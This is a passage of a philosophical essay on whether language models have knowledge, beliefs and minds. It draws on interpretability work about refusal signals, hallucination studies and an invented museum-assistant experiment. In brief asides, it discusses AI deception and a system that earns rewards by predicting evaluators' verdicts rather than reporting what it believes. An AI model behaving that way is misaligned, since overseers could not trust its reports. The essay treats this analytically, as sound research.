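A model might respond differently to good and bad routes, which would make them easier to tell apart. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two older models questions along with evidence that led to the right answer by luck. For arithmetic problems, the evidence was faulty working with a correct final result. GPT-3.5's stated confidence rose from 74% without any working to 99% with the faulty working, almost as high as with sound working. GPT-4o's fell from 92% to 83%, so it apparently responded to the faults. Newer models may be better at noticing such faults, but no model can notice a fault that leaves no trace in the text, as in the lighthouse case.

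Critics can fairly say that a measurement that checks for a true answer, favoured by the model and reached by a reliable route, uses one of the definitions of knowledge that philosophers tried after Gettier. This does not show that knowledge consists of those parts, just as detecting measles by its antibodies does not show that measles consists of antibodies. But it does mean that every existing measurement of a model's knowledge must first find a state that favours an answer.

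### Paris, or what texts say about Paris?

So far we have assumed that the state concerns the lighthouse or the bus. A language model learns by predicting text, so its state might instead concern what people write. A model that favours "Paris" after "The capital of France is" could have information about a city, or only about which word usually comes next.

Learning from texts does not settle whether a language model's states are about the world. Most people who know that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia have only read or heard it, and their belief is still about the city. If externalism about content is right, a word can refer to a city because the people who passed the word on were in contact with the city.

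Calderon and colleagues' results are also compatible with both readings. GPT-5 scored 83% on questions that followed the order of the source text and 74% on questions that reversed it, which suggests that its access to a fact depends on how the text states it. But in multiple-choice tests the reversed questions were no harder, so the model had not merely stored a sequence of words. People also find the alphabet harder to recite backwards, even though they know the order of the letters.

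A better test uses cases where the reports differ from the facts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The wind gauge jams, so every report now shows no wind. If the system has learned about the jam and still answers "no wind", it is probably just repeating the reports. If it instead estimates the wind from the other measurements, its answers depend on the weather itself.

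The same test is harder to apply to a model trained on most of what people have written. Suppose a thousand websites say a statue is bronze, but one careful survey shows it is iron. A model that answers "iron" may be tracking the statue, or it may be predicting what a well-informed author would write. In a related result, Friedl and colleagues prove that training on developers' feedback cannot guarantee a system that reports what it believes if the feedback depends only on behaviour, even if it is always correct. This is because a system that predicts the evaluators' verdicts could get the same rewards.

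### Interpreting a system so as to maximise its knowledge

Donald Davidson argued that we should interpret people as having mostly true beliefs. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Williamson proposed instead that, other things being equal, the right interpretation is the one on which the subject knows the most. He offered this as a general account of what makes a state about one thing and not another.

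An example shows how the two principles differ. Suppose that a model has learned 1,000 statements about places. It learned 900 of them from a careful gazetteer, including ten about a town called Westby. The other 100 come from a hoax guide to Westby, and 40 of these are true by luck. By coincidence, all 110 statements about Westby are true of a distant town that none of the training texts mention. We can compare three interpretations:

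| What the statements are about | True beliefs | Known |
|---|---|---|
| The places named, with "Westby" meaning Westby | 940 | 900 |
| The places named, with "Westby" meaning the distant town | 1,000 | 890 |
| What the training texts say | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Maximising true belief favours the distant town over Westby, which is absurd because nothing connects the model with that town. Maximising knowledge correctly ranks Westby above the distant town, because the gazetteer is a good source on Westby and not a source on the other town.

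But the model counts as knowing the most when its states are interpreted as being about texts. If it learned from reliable text that Paris is the capital of France, it knows one thing on either interpretation, about the city or about the texts. If it got this from a corrupted source that happened to be right, it doesn't know that Paris is the capital, but it still knows what the source said. The text interpretation therefore never reduces how much the model counts as knowing, and sometimes increases it.

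This would prove too much, because it also applies to people who learn geography from books. Williamson could reply that such a person knows both what the book said and where the city is. In the example, crediting the model with both kinds of knowledge gives a total of 1,900, more than the text interpretation gives. But we could raise the total for almost any system by crediting it with more kinds of knowledge, so we need evidence from the system's behavior that it has the additional knowledge. We also have to assume that it is the sort of thing that can know.

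We have such evidence for people, who buy tickets to Paris and are annoyed if they arrive somewhere else. For a model that only continues documents, both readings predict the same output, and maximising knowledge does not decide between them. A model that controls a real oven gives us more evidence. If it sets the oven to 350°F, sees that the cake is still raw in the middle and leaves it in for longer, its behaviour depends on the cake as well as on the text of recipes. How the model uses its information, rather than a count of what it would know, then supports the reading on which that information is about baking.

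## Reading a model's beliefs off what it knows

Suppose we have established that a language model knows certain things, despite the difficulties of measuring this. The as-if account then suggests a way to find out what else it believes:

1. Collect propositions that the model knows.
2. Record how it treats them. Does it state them without hedging, reason from them, act on them when it has tools, and keep to them when someone disagrees?
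3. See whether it treats some further proposition in the same ways.

If a false proposition passes, the model has a false belief.

### A test with museum closing days

Suppose an assistant plans city trips and can buy tickets online. It has learned the weekly closing days of twenty museums from their own websites, for example that the Louvre is closed on Tuesdays. It has also picked up somewhere that the Prado is closed on Mondays, which is false. It has learned nothing about a certain village museum. If a user insists on an answer about that museum, the assistant says it is closed on Mondays, because many museums are.

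An experimenter runs four tests, 100 times each. The figures are invented.

| What the assistant does | Twenty museums it knows about (average) | The Prado on Mondays | The village museum on Mondays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the closing day without hedging when a user insists on an answer | 96 | 95 | 88 |
| Warns a user who plans to visit on that day | 94 | 91 | 14 |
| Declines to buy a ticket for that day | 92 | 90 | 9 |
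| Keeps to its answer when a user doubts it without giving a reason | 81 | 78 | 17 |

The assistant treats the false claim about the Prado almost exactly as it treats what it knows, so on the as-if account it believes that claim. It treats the claim about the village museum like knowledge only when it has to name a day.

The bottom row shows why the comparison is useful. This assistant gives in to a doubtful user about a fifth of the time even when it knows the answer. An experimenter who assumed that believers never give in would conclude that the assistant has no beliefs about museums.

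The experimenter also has to rule out other explanations, such as that the assistant might warn people against visiting any museum on a Monday. She can check this with museums that it knows are open on Mondays. She also needs to compare its responses to evidence fairly. The Prado's website would correct the assistant, while the Louvre's would confirm what it already knows, so she would need to show it an equally convincing fake Louvre page that contradicts what it knows.

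Slocum and colleagues' models used and defended false claims from their training documents, which comes close to passing a test of this kind. But the experiment did not compare how the models treated these claims with how they treated facts they knew, so it covers only part of the test.

### What a flat statement shows

Stating something without hedging is the easiest behaviour to record but the weakest evidence of belief, because people can say a sentence without asserting it, as an actor does on stage.

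In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise this difference in other speakers. They asked twelve models whether a speaker made sense when she said things like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves of such a sentence could be true, but it is absurd to assert them together, which philosophers call Moore's paradox. The models generally accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions.

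In another version, Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet and added that she did not believe it. Acceptance rose by an average of 40 percentage points, and by 53 when the models reasoned before answering. So most of the models distinguished asserting something from reading it aloud.

This does not show that a model's own sentences are assertions. Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what Robin could say in various states of mind, and separately what state of mind she must be in if she says a given sentence. The two sets of answers did not match, and the researchers concluded that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not a requirement on speakers. So an unhedged sentence from a model could still be more like Robin's reading than her testimony.

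### How a model decides whether to answer

Researchers can also look inside a model to see what leads it to answer. Before assistant training, a model given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" has to continue the text, and "pickleball" is a plausible way to do so. After assistant training, a model may reply that it has no record of such a person.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how this happens in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of internal signals that make the model more likely to decline to answer, and these seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Unfamiliar names strengthen these signals, while familiar names activate others that suppress the refusal, so the model can answer.

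To test this account, the researchers strengthened or suppressed the signals for a familiar name or a known answer while the model was running:

| Question | Usual response | Change to the "known" signals | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Suppressed | Sometimes a word suggesting doubt, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declines | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, even chess |
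| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthened | Invents an answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | A famous paper that he did not write | Strongly suppressed | Eventually declines |

Karpathy is a well-known researcher in deep learning, the field of the paper that the model named. The signals for known names and answers were active for him, though more weakly than for Jordan. These signals apparently suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall one of his papers, and the model then guessed a plausible answer.

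The account is incomplete. The researchers expected that strengthening the signals for unfamiliar names would make the model decline the question about Jordan, but it did not. Many of the changes also had to be much larger than the signals' normal activity to have interesting effects.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar signals in Google's much smaller Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. One component was active almost only for known names, and another almost only for unknown ones, including "Michael Joordan" and the film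 "20 Angry Men".

Strengthening the unknown-name component made the smaller model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Removing that component's influence made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name component made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist, although it reduced refusals only slightly overall.

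Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Certain parts of the model carry facts from a name to the point where the model produces its answer. Strengthening the unknown-name component made these parts draw less on the name, even when the name was famous. The component therefore affects the model's recall as well as its decision to answer. They found that the component already existed before the model was trained as an assistant, which suggests that this training put it to a new use.

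### Familiar names and missing facts

A model may recognise a name without having the fact a user wants. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the two separately in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. Each model answered questions about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones, five times each.

Even in the smallest model, a probe could tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly before the model began its answer. But the smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five answers, while the largest described 19. Some answers failed only because they hit a length limit. Under a more lenient standard, the numbers were 6 and 33.

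Of the models' 2,520 answers, 1,680 were about obscure or invented athletes, but in total only two were refusals and one was hedged. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals and hedging. Still, a signal that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones evidently does not guarantee that a model will use it to decide whether to answer.

How often a model invents an answer also varies with the type of question. *Relational linearity* is the idea that, for some types, one simple formula roughly converts a model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer. A model could apply such a formula even to a name that wasn't in its training data. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested this with invented subjects and 15 types of question. In four models, the better such a formula fitted a type of question, the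 more often the model tended to invent an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

Fame alone does not explain the errors either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes questions in which models chose between scientists. Every model made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, though one might expect more. One GPT model's error rate was 8% in these cases and 14% in the rest.

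A model may also answer a question even when it carries information that it should decline. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights just before they produced the first word of a reply. They took each model's score for the most likely first word of an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely first word of a phrase such as "I don't know". A positive result means the model leans towards answering.

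The difference was usually larger for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, but on average it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Parts of the model that favoured answering acted in the earlier layers, and parts that favoured declining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the result. A small classifier trained on the activity of these parts was 12 percentage points more accurate than the model at deciding whether to answer.

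Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe invented answers as failures of control rather than knowledge. This fits their unanswerable questions, but the classifier shows only that the model's activity carries useful information about whether the model can answer, not that the model knows it cannot.

### Botched knowing or false familiarity?

For Williamson, mere belief is botched knowing, because the believer relies on a proposition the way people properly rely on what they know. The Karpathy error looks similar at first. The signals for familiar names and known answers help the model answer when it has the answer, but here they were active when it did not.

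But these signals concern a name or a topic, and they can be active before the model has settled on a paper. They are not an attitude to the proposition that Karpathy wrote that particular paper. At most, the model treats the question as one it can answer. Someone who sees a familiar painting may likewise feel sure she knows who painted it, and then say "Monet" because nothing better comes to mind. She wrongly thought she knew the answer, but she may not believe that Monet painted it.

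We could test whether the model believes its answer by starting a new conversation and asking who wrote the famous paper. If it gives the real authors and leaves Karpathy out, it was not relying on its earlier answer. The new conversation is important because a model's own words become part of the text it continues. After it has named the paper, it may discuss what Karpathy discovered in it just to stay consistent with what it already wrote.

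Errors that come from learned associations are better candidates for botched knowing. Cheang and colleagues distinguished these from other errors by blocking the flow of information from the name in the question. If this changed the model's prediction a lot, the error depended on what the model associated with that name. One such error is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. By contrast, a model may say that the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland without drawing much on her name.

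The difference affected training. When the researchers trained a model to decline questions of the Johnston type while still answering questions it had got right, it learned to decline 82% of the Johnston-type questions. With questions of the Obama type, it learned to decline only 33%. These errors were hard for the model to separate from correct recall because both used much the same internal process.

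This process usually gives Obama-type errors a better claim than the Johnston guess to be knowing gone wrong, but it does not make them beliefs. A model might say "Chicago" by association and then correctly write in a biography that Obama was born and grew up in Honolulu. Whether the model believes the error depends on what else it does with that error. False familiarity can therefore contribute to a false belief without being a belief itself.

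### Why a guess is not yet a belief

Models vary a great deal in how often they answer without knowing. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share that the model guessed at instead of declining to answer.

This rate leaves out questions the model answers correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the other 40, it gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times. A model with a lower rate could still give more wrong answers if it knew much less.

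*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that when asked about people, some models often said they did not know the person, while others always produced a confident biography. The second group may not have many more beliefs about strangers, because developers can reward models for guessing. Similarly, a student who loses no marks for a wrong answer has good reason to answer every question, even when she doesn't believe what she writes.

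A model can give the same answer every time and still be guessing. If users insisted on a closing day for the village museum, the assistant would probably always name Monday, its best guess. Asking repeatedly still helps to identify correct answers. Brzezinka measured how much five answers to a question differed in meaning, and in the best case this measure ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 87% of the time. But agreement among the answers shows only that the model favours one answer. The model must also rely on that answer elsewhere before we can call it an outright belief.

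### Acting as though one had observed it

A definition of belief from AI research makes reliance easier to test. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), needed one in order to say when an AI system deceives someone, since deceiving people involves making them believe something false. On their definition, an agent believes a proposition when making a decision if:

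- it acts as it would if it had observed that the proposition was true, and
- it would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

To apply this to the Prado, the experimenter asks the assistant three times to plan a Monday in Madrid. The first time, she gives it no information about opening hours, and it leaves the Prado out. The second time, she includes a reliable notice that the museum is shut on Mondays, and it leaves the Prado out again. The third time, the notice gives the true opening hours, and it includes the Prado. Both conditions hold, so the assistant believed that the museum was shut on Mondays when it had no notice.

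The second condition serves the same purpose as one of the earlier checks. If the assistant left museums out of every Monday plan, it would leave the Prado out in all three cases, and its behaviour would be no evidence of what it believes about the opening hours.

This definition resembles the as-if account, and Williamson counts seeing that something is so as one way of knowing it. But observing is easier to arrange than knowing, because the experimenter can show the assistant a notice without first deciding which of its existing states are knowledge. The notice can also be false, as long as the assistant trusts it as it would an observation. If the assistant distrusts notices from users, the experiment measures that distrust instead.

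The definition also applies to one decision at a time, which causes a problem when an agent is merely being careful. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the Prado is open. A visit is worth 10 points to the traveller if the museum is open, and a wasted trip is worth −20. The expected value of going is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the assistant leaves the Prado out. It would also leave the Prado out if it had observed that the museum was shut, and would include it if it had observed that the museum was open. By the definition, the assistant therefore believes the museum is shut, even though it thinks the museum is probably open.

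If the penalty for a wasted trip were only 5 points, the expected value would be 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, and the assistant would include the Prado. Testing several decisions with different stakes would therefore expose the mistake. The as-if account compares how the assistant treats a proposition across many situations, so it handles this case better but is harder to apply.

Ward also helped develop a later theory, which Friedl and colleagues use to study how developers might train a system to report honestly. They represent the system's beliefs as a probabilistic model of what causes what. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. In their example, a referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen make a mistake and he repeats their call, he is honest but wrong.

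By this standard, "Monday" could be an honest answer about the village museum even if the assistant thought it only 30% likely, as long as it thought every other answer was less likely. The definition suits a system that has to give its best guess. But even if a system always answered honestly in this sense, we could not tell from that which of its answers it believes outright.

### Starting from belief instead

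Researchers could also look for beliefs without first identifying knowledge. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recommend looking for an internal marker that tags sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They are sceptical of methods that rely on behaviour. Offering a person bets can show how likely she thinks something is, but a language model cannot collect winnings and might have no preference for receiving them.

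They also pointed out that models had few ways to act on the world. This is less true now that models book tickets and run programs, so behavioural tests have become more useful. But looking inside a model still has an advantage, because researchers can alter its internal activity and see exactly what changes.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, which a marker can meet to a greater or lesser degree. In the museum example, they would require roughly the following:

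- *Accuracy*: the marker is mostly right about matters on which we have good reason to think the assistant well informed, such as the Louvre's closing day.
- *Coherence*: it does not tag both "The Prado is open on Mondays" and "The Prado is shut on Mondays" as true.
- *Uniformity*: the same marker works for museums, chemistry and other subjects.
- *Use*: the assistant uses the marker, so changing the tag on the claim about the Prado changes its plans or answers.

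The criteria help explain why the signals for familiar names are not beliefs. Those signals affect what a model writes, and they work for several kinds of name. But they respond to Michael Jordan's name whether the sentence says he plays basketball or chess, so they cannot mark one claim as true and the other as false. Ferrando and colleagues found another component that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. It came closer to tracking accuracy, but when a wrong answer was compared with a right one, it was more active before the wrong one only 73% of the time. It also seems to indicate general uncertainty rather than the truth of a particular claim.

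The accuracy criterion brings back something like knowledge, because to apply it we need subjects on which the model is well informed. But the model doesn't have to *know* these things in Williamson's sense, since a marker could be accurate about facts the model learned by luck. Once a marker meets the criterion, it can reveal false beliefs as well as true ones.

The use criterion is closest to the as-if account, but it tests for a single internal state behind the behaviour. Several states might lead a model to rely on the claim about the Prado, with one affecting its plans and another its answers. The model would then do well in the museum test but badly on uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief do not require an internal marker. They look for one because they want a representation that researchers can measure and that helps explain what the model does.

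### Whether knowledge adds anything

One objection to the as-if definition is that it no longer needs to mention knowledge once we specify how a believer treats a proposition. But knowledge was useful in the museum test. The closing days the assistant knew showed how firmly it holds to anything, so the experimenter did not mistake its habit of giving in for a lack of belief.

But the assistant did not have to *know* the twenty closing days for them to serve as a standard of comparison. Suppose it had learned them from a list whose compiler had made them up, and all twenty happened to be right. It could have treated them in the same ways, and the experimenter would have had the same standard. She needs only a set of propositions on which the assistant clearly relies, and she can find those by measuring reliance. She could also supply reliable notices, as in the test based on Ward and colleagues'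 definition.

Knowledge becomes more useful for prediction if the assistant goes on to investigate. Suppose it has two correct closing days, one from a museum's website and one from the invented list, and at first relies equally on both. If it checks its sources, it may discover that the list's compiler made things up and stop relying on the second day, even though that day is correct. What the assistant knew at the start would help to predict what it relies on later, as it did for the burglar who searched all night. The experimenter would miss this difference if she measured reliance only at the start, and a second measurement would show the change only after it had happened. She could predict the change from the quality of the sources without using the word "knowledge", but source quality is much of what separates knowledge from a lucky true belief.

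## Whether calling it knowledge already assumes a mind

The museum test began with closing days that the assistant knew, and a sceptic can object to that first step. If only something with a mind can know anything, then saying that the assistant knows when the Louvre is closed already assumes that it has a mind. People who doubt that models have beliefs usually also doubt that they have minds.

### From knowing to having a mind

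The objection is a short argument:

1. Knowing is a mental state.
2. Only something with a mind can be in a mental state.
3. So if a language model knows that Paris is the capital of France, it has a mind.

Williamson cannot reject step 1, because it is his own view. Philosophers who define knowledge as a kind of belief reach the same conclusion, since believing is a mental state too. So the argument gives no reason to return to the older order of explanation, but it limits what the reversed order can achieve. A model cannot be more likely to know something than it is to have a mind. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a mind cannot consistently think there is a 60% chance that it knows the capital of France.

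Two of Williamson's conditions on verbs like "know" seem to strengthen the objection. One is that such a verb typically takes an animate subject, but this allows for exceptions. In *Attributing Knowledge*, Azzouni (2020) suggests that we can attribute knowledge equally to children, animals of all kinds and devices.

The other condition, that a knower must grasp the proposition, is harder to meet. According to Williamson, grasping a proposition takes "some minimal ability to deal rationally with it". A parrot that squawks "Paris" whenever it hears "capital of France" does not know that Paris is the capital, because it cannot use that claim for anything else, such as ruling out Lyon. So before we credit a model with knowing anything, we need evidence that it can reason a little about what it supposedly knows, and that is already evidence of a mind.

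How much this matters depends on what having a mind is. It may just be being in mental states, as having a criminal record is just having convictions. On this view, a model would have a mind simply because it knew things, and step 3 would add no further requirement. If having a mind also requires something else, such as consciousness, we would need separate evidence of that before we could say that the model knows anything.

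### Learning that something has a mind

A defender of the reversed order can accept the argument and still deny that it blocks the inquiry. Every widow has been married, but you can learn that a stranger was once married by learning that she is a widow. Similarly, you might learn that something has a mind by learning that it knows something. People readily say that a dog knows where its lead hangs without having a view on whether dogs have beliefs. Williamson suggests that this is how humans naturally think about such matters, and mentions that much classical Indian philosophy of knowledge also puts knowledge first.

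This reply is right about entailment, but it works only with the right kind of evidence. In Fred Dretske's example, a zoo visitor sees a striped animal in the zebra pen. If the animal is a zebra, it is not a mule painted to look like a zebra. But the stripes are no evidence against a painted mule, because a painted mule would have them too. Similarly, a model's correct answers support the claim that it has a mind only if something without a mind would be less likely to give them.

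### From answers to knowledge to belief

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue in just this direction. They start from what anyone can observe. When a user asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and correctly answers that it is Paris. It can also plan a weekend there. If it attributes a book to the wrong philosopher and a user points this out, it acknowledges the mistake. They then add a series of links:

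- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean and how their meanings combine.
- Anything that gets a range of questions about a subject right, and does so reliably, knows things about that subject.
- Anything that knows things also believes them.
- Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are actions.
- Anything that acts has intentions, and anything that has intentions has goals.
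- Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and choose answers to questions, can reason.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans. They argue from knowledge to belief, but do not define belief in terms of knowledge. They set consciousness aside, arguing that researchers can study what animals believe and want without first deciding whether the animals are conscious.

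Cappelen and Dever treat the links as evidence, not as definitions. This is their answer to readers who take them for functionalists. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, so imagined systems that behave just like people but have no minds are a problem for them. Cappelen and Dever reply that such systems show only that behaviour can mislead us. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we can reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though he might be innocent.

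They distinguish three kinds of opponent. The *humanist* accepts the links but says that models lack something that knowledge or belief requires, such as a body or a concept of truth. The book answers eight objections of this kind. One is that models cannot know anything because they lack justification, and the book replies that models have evidence that justifies their beliefs. Strange mistakes do not show that models lack minds either, since nobody doubts that small children have minds, even though they give irrelevant answers or burst into tears because an imaginary friend told them to.

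The *atomist* accepts that models answer questions but draws no further conclusions. Adam, an atomist, asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the capital of Spain, and it answers "Madrid". He accepts this as an answer but denies that Claude knows that Madrid is the capital. Cappelen and Dever object that we find out what people know from their answers, as teachers do with tests, so Adam needs a reason to apply a different standard to Claude. They add that without knowledge, Claude's correct answers would look like "an unexplained fluke".

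It is fair to ask Adam why Claude's answers are right, but they need not be a fluke if Claude lacks knowledge. A pocket calculator gets its sums right because of how its makers designed it, and this explanation doesn't mention anything the calculator knows. Similarly, Adam can say that Claude gets capital cities right because its training text mostly did. Anyone defending the link between right answers and knowledge has to show that this explanation leaves something out.

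### How good people are at recognising minds

The *reductionist* denies that models answer questions at all. This is the most serious challenge, because answering is a speech act on Cappelen and Dever's own list, so anyone who says a model answers questions has already attributed something mental to it.

They reply that people are excellent at detecting minds, and that many people who have used these models judge that the models say and believe things. They conclude that there is a great deal of strong evidence that the models do, and that we should accept this unless there is evidence to the contrary. If pressed for a figure, they would put people's reliability well above 99%, since hardly anyone thinks a refrigerator has a mind or a neighbour lacks one.

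The obvious difficulty is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to produce canned replies. Cappelen and Dever answer that it fooled people only briefly, if at all. In one transcript, a vice-president who did not realise he was writing to a program lost patience after four sentences. People have spent far longer talking to current models.

But people built up this record of recognising minds by judging things like neighbours, dogs and refrigerators, almost none of which had learned to write from an enormous amount of human writing. Cappelen and Dever consider the suggestion that we are good at recognising minds only because we are good at recognising *people*. They reply that readers attribute minds to fictional creatures with very unfamiliar bodies. That is a weak reply, because a story's author decides that its creatures have minds and the reader accepts this.

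A hypothetical example shows how much the comparison matters. Suppose that before talking to a system, we think it is equally likely to have a mind or not. Suppose also that a system with a mind would have a 99% chance of answering as well as this one does.

| Chance that a system without a mind would answer as well | Chance that this system has a mind, given its answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.001) = 99.9% |
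| 90% | 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.9) = 52% |

The top row is about right for refrigerators. For language models, the two sides disagree about the figure in the left-hand column. Cappelen and Dever correctly point out that nobody has shown that text prediction without understanding accounts for everything these models do. But nobody has ruled it out either, and until someone does, fluent answers to familiar questions are weaker evidence than Cappelen and Dever suppose. It is as if we had learned, in the case of Jones, that a company was shooting a crime film in the building. Success on tasks that a mindless predictor should do badly on, such as problems that no training text comes close to solving, would be stronger evidence.

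### A thinner kind of knowledge

One could also give up step 1 for models and use "knowledge" in a thinner sense that does not imply a mind. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, allows one such sense, in which a model stores or contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does. But if someone said that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was, he would take this as a figure of speech.

The thin sense of "knowledge" causes trouble when we use it to define belief. An encyclopedia prints, indexes and cross-references a wrong date exactly as it does the correct ones. If believing something meant treating it like the knowledge one contains, the encyclopedia would believe every error it printed.

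On the computer scientists' notion of knowledge, the controller of a water tank can know that the water is high. This notion does a little better because the controller acts, and when its switch is stuck, it responds to an almost empty tank as if it were full. But the controller can only use the information to shut off the inflow. It cannot combine the information with anything else, so it does not grasp a proposition in Williamson's sense.

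Dretske's notion of carrying information, described by Goldstein and Levinstein in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), is a more promising starting point. A state carries the information that p if, given certain background conditions, the probability of p is 1 when something is in that state. In this sense nothing can carry false information, so the notion is factive, as knowing is. Dretske also used it to explain how a state can be wrong: a state represents that p if it carried the information that p at the end of the period in which the system learned to use it. If a controller learns to rely on a switch that, during the learning period, is on only when the water is high, then the "on" state represents high water, even after the switch starts to stick.

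Dretske's rule resembles Williamson's theory in explaining failure by reference to success, and it does not assume a mind. But it covers only errors that arise after learning, and the errors that matter most in language models are falsehoods learned from the start. The assistant, for example, learned the false claim that the Prado is closed on Mondays from an inaccurate source. Its state never carried that information, so by Dretske's rule alone, it does not represent the Prado as closed then.

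Even if someone repaired the rule, the result might not be belief. Williamson says that the function of beliefs and similar states is to let us "engage intelligently with the world". A researcher who only wants to predict which wrong closing days the assistant will give travellers may not need a state with that function. She can derive an equally thin kind of belief from thin knowledge. But since neither requires a mind, she cannot conclude that the assistant thinks the Prado is closed.

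Systems vary in how far they can use their information. The tank controller uses what it registers in one way, while the travel assistant can use information about a closing day to plan a trip, warn a user or refuse to buy a ticket. The more uses a system has for its information, and the better they fit together, the harder it is to say what thin belief lacks. Calling the belief "thin" then no longer lets the researcher avoid the original question, because her evidence would also support ordinary belief.

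### No mind without a capacity to know

Williamson also conjectures the converse, that nothing could have a mind without a capacity for knowledge. Perception aims at perceiving that something is so, and memory aims at remembering that something is so. He counts success in either as a way of knowing. His conjecture rests on the suggestion that a creature may be unable to perceive or remember at all unless it can sometimes succeed.

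The conjecture depends on that "if". People can aim at things they have no capacity to achieve, as Hobbes did when he tried to square the circle. But he succeeded at plenty of other things, and a creature with a memory that could never get anything right is much harder to imagine. The conjecture requires only a *capacity* for knowledge. Suppose a woman's brain is kept in a vat and fed false experiences. She may know almost nothing about her surroundings and still have the capacity to know about them.

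If the conjecture is true, a proof that models could never know anything would show that they have no minds. Evidence that they can know things would show much less, because the conjecture makes a capacity for knowledge necessary for having a mind, but not sufficient.

Suppose that 20 of 100 systems have minds, and that we test them all for something every mind needs. All 20 pass, and so do 40 of the other 80. A system that passes has a 20 in 60 (33%) chance of having a mind, up from 20% before the test, and a system that fails does not have one.

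The first two steps of the objection imply that whatever knows something has a mind, but they apply only to something that knows in the full sense. Since it is in doubt whether a model does, they do not supply the missing half. A capacity to know is not enough. Even a network with random weights has that capacity in a loose sense, because training might turn it into something that knows. Thin knowledge, which the tank controller has, is not enough either.

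### Responding to evidence

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, offer one of the strongest arguments on the sceptical side:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are by nature rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain in *How LLMs Might Think* that, for Stoljar and Zhang, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it arrives at. A model's starting beliefs, if it had any, would be about which pieces of text tend to follow which. Concluding anything about France from them would confuse words with things. If the model's conclusions were also about words, its inferences could be correct, but it would be thinking only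 about words.

The argument is about thinking in general, so if it succeeds, models have neither knowledge nor belief. But facts about words can be evidence about other things. An archaeologist who finds the same king's name on a hundred inscriptions can reasonably conclude that he ruled there if she knows something about who puts up inscriptions. The question is whether a model has any such background knowledge.

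Here the reversed order does change the force of the argument. In *Knowledge First*, Williamson describes a view on which our evidence consists of the facts we know. If that is right, we cannot settle what evidence a model has before settling what it knows. Suppose it knows that Paris is the capital of France and that Paris is on the Seine. Both facts then belong to its evidence, and it is right to conclude that the capital of France is on the Seine. Step 2 is therefore true only if the model lacks such knowledge, so a critic cannot use that step to show that the model lacks it. The fact that the model receives only text is not enough to show this either, because people's eyes receive only light, and most of what people learn by looking is about other things.

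Gottlieb and colleagues attack step 1 instead. Stoljar and Zhang defend the step by imagining a creature whose beliefs never support one another. They say we should conclude that this creature is not a thinker, rather than that it is a wildly irrational one. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that being irrational means making incorrect inferences, which are still inferences, and that inferring is a kind of thinking. A mathematics teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's work still takes the pupil to have made an inference.

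This reply establishes less than it seems to. A misspelt word is still a word, but a string with every letter wrong has nothing to make it a misspelling of any particular word. Stoljar and Zhang can likewise agree that a system that infers badly is still thinking, and say that a system whose transitions never make sense is not inferring at all. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that a mind could have a bad rule built into it, such as inferring "it rained" from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "the ground is wet". But wet ground is evidence that it rained, so by Stoljar and Zhang's standard this inference may often be correct.

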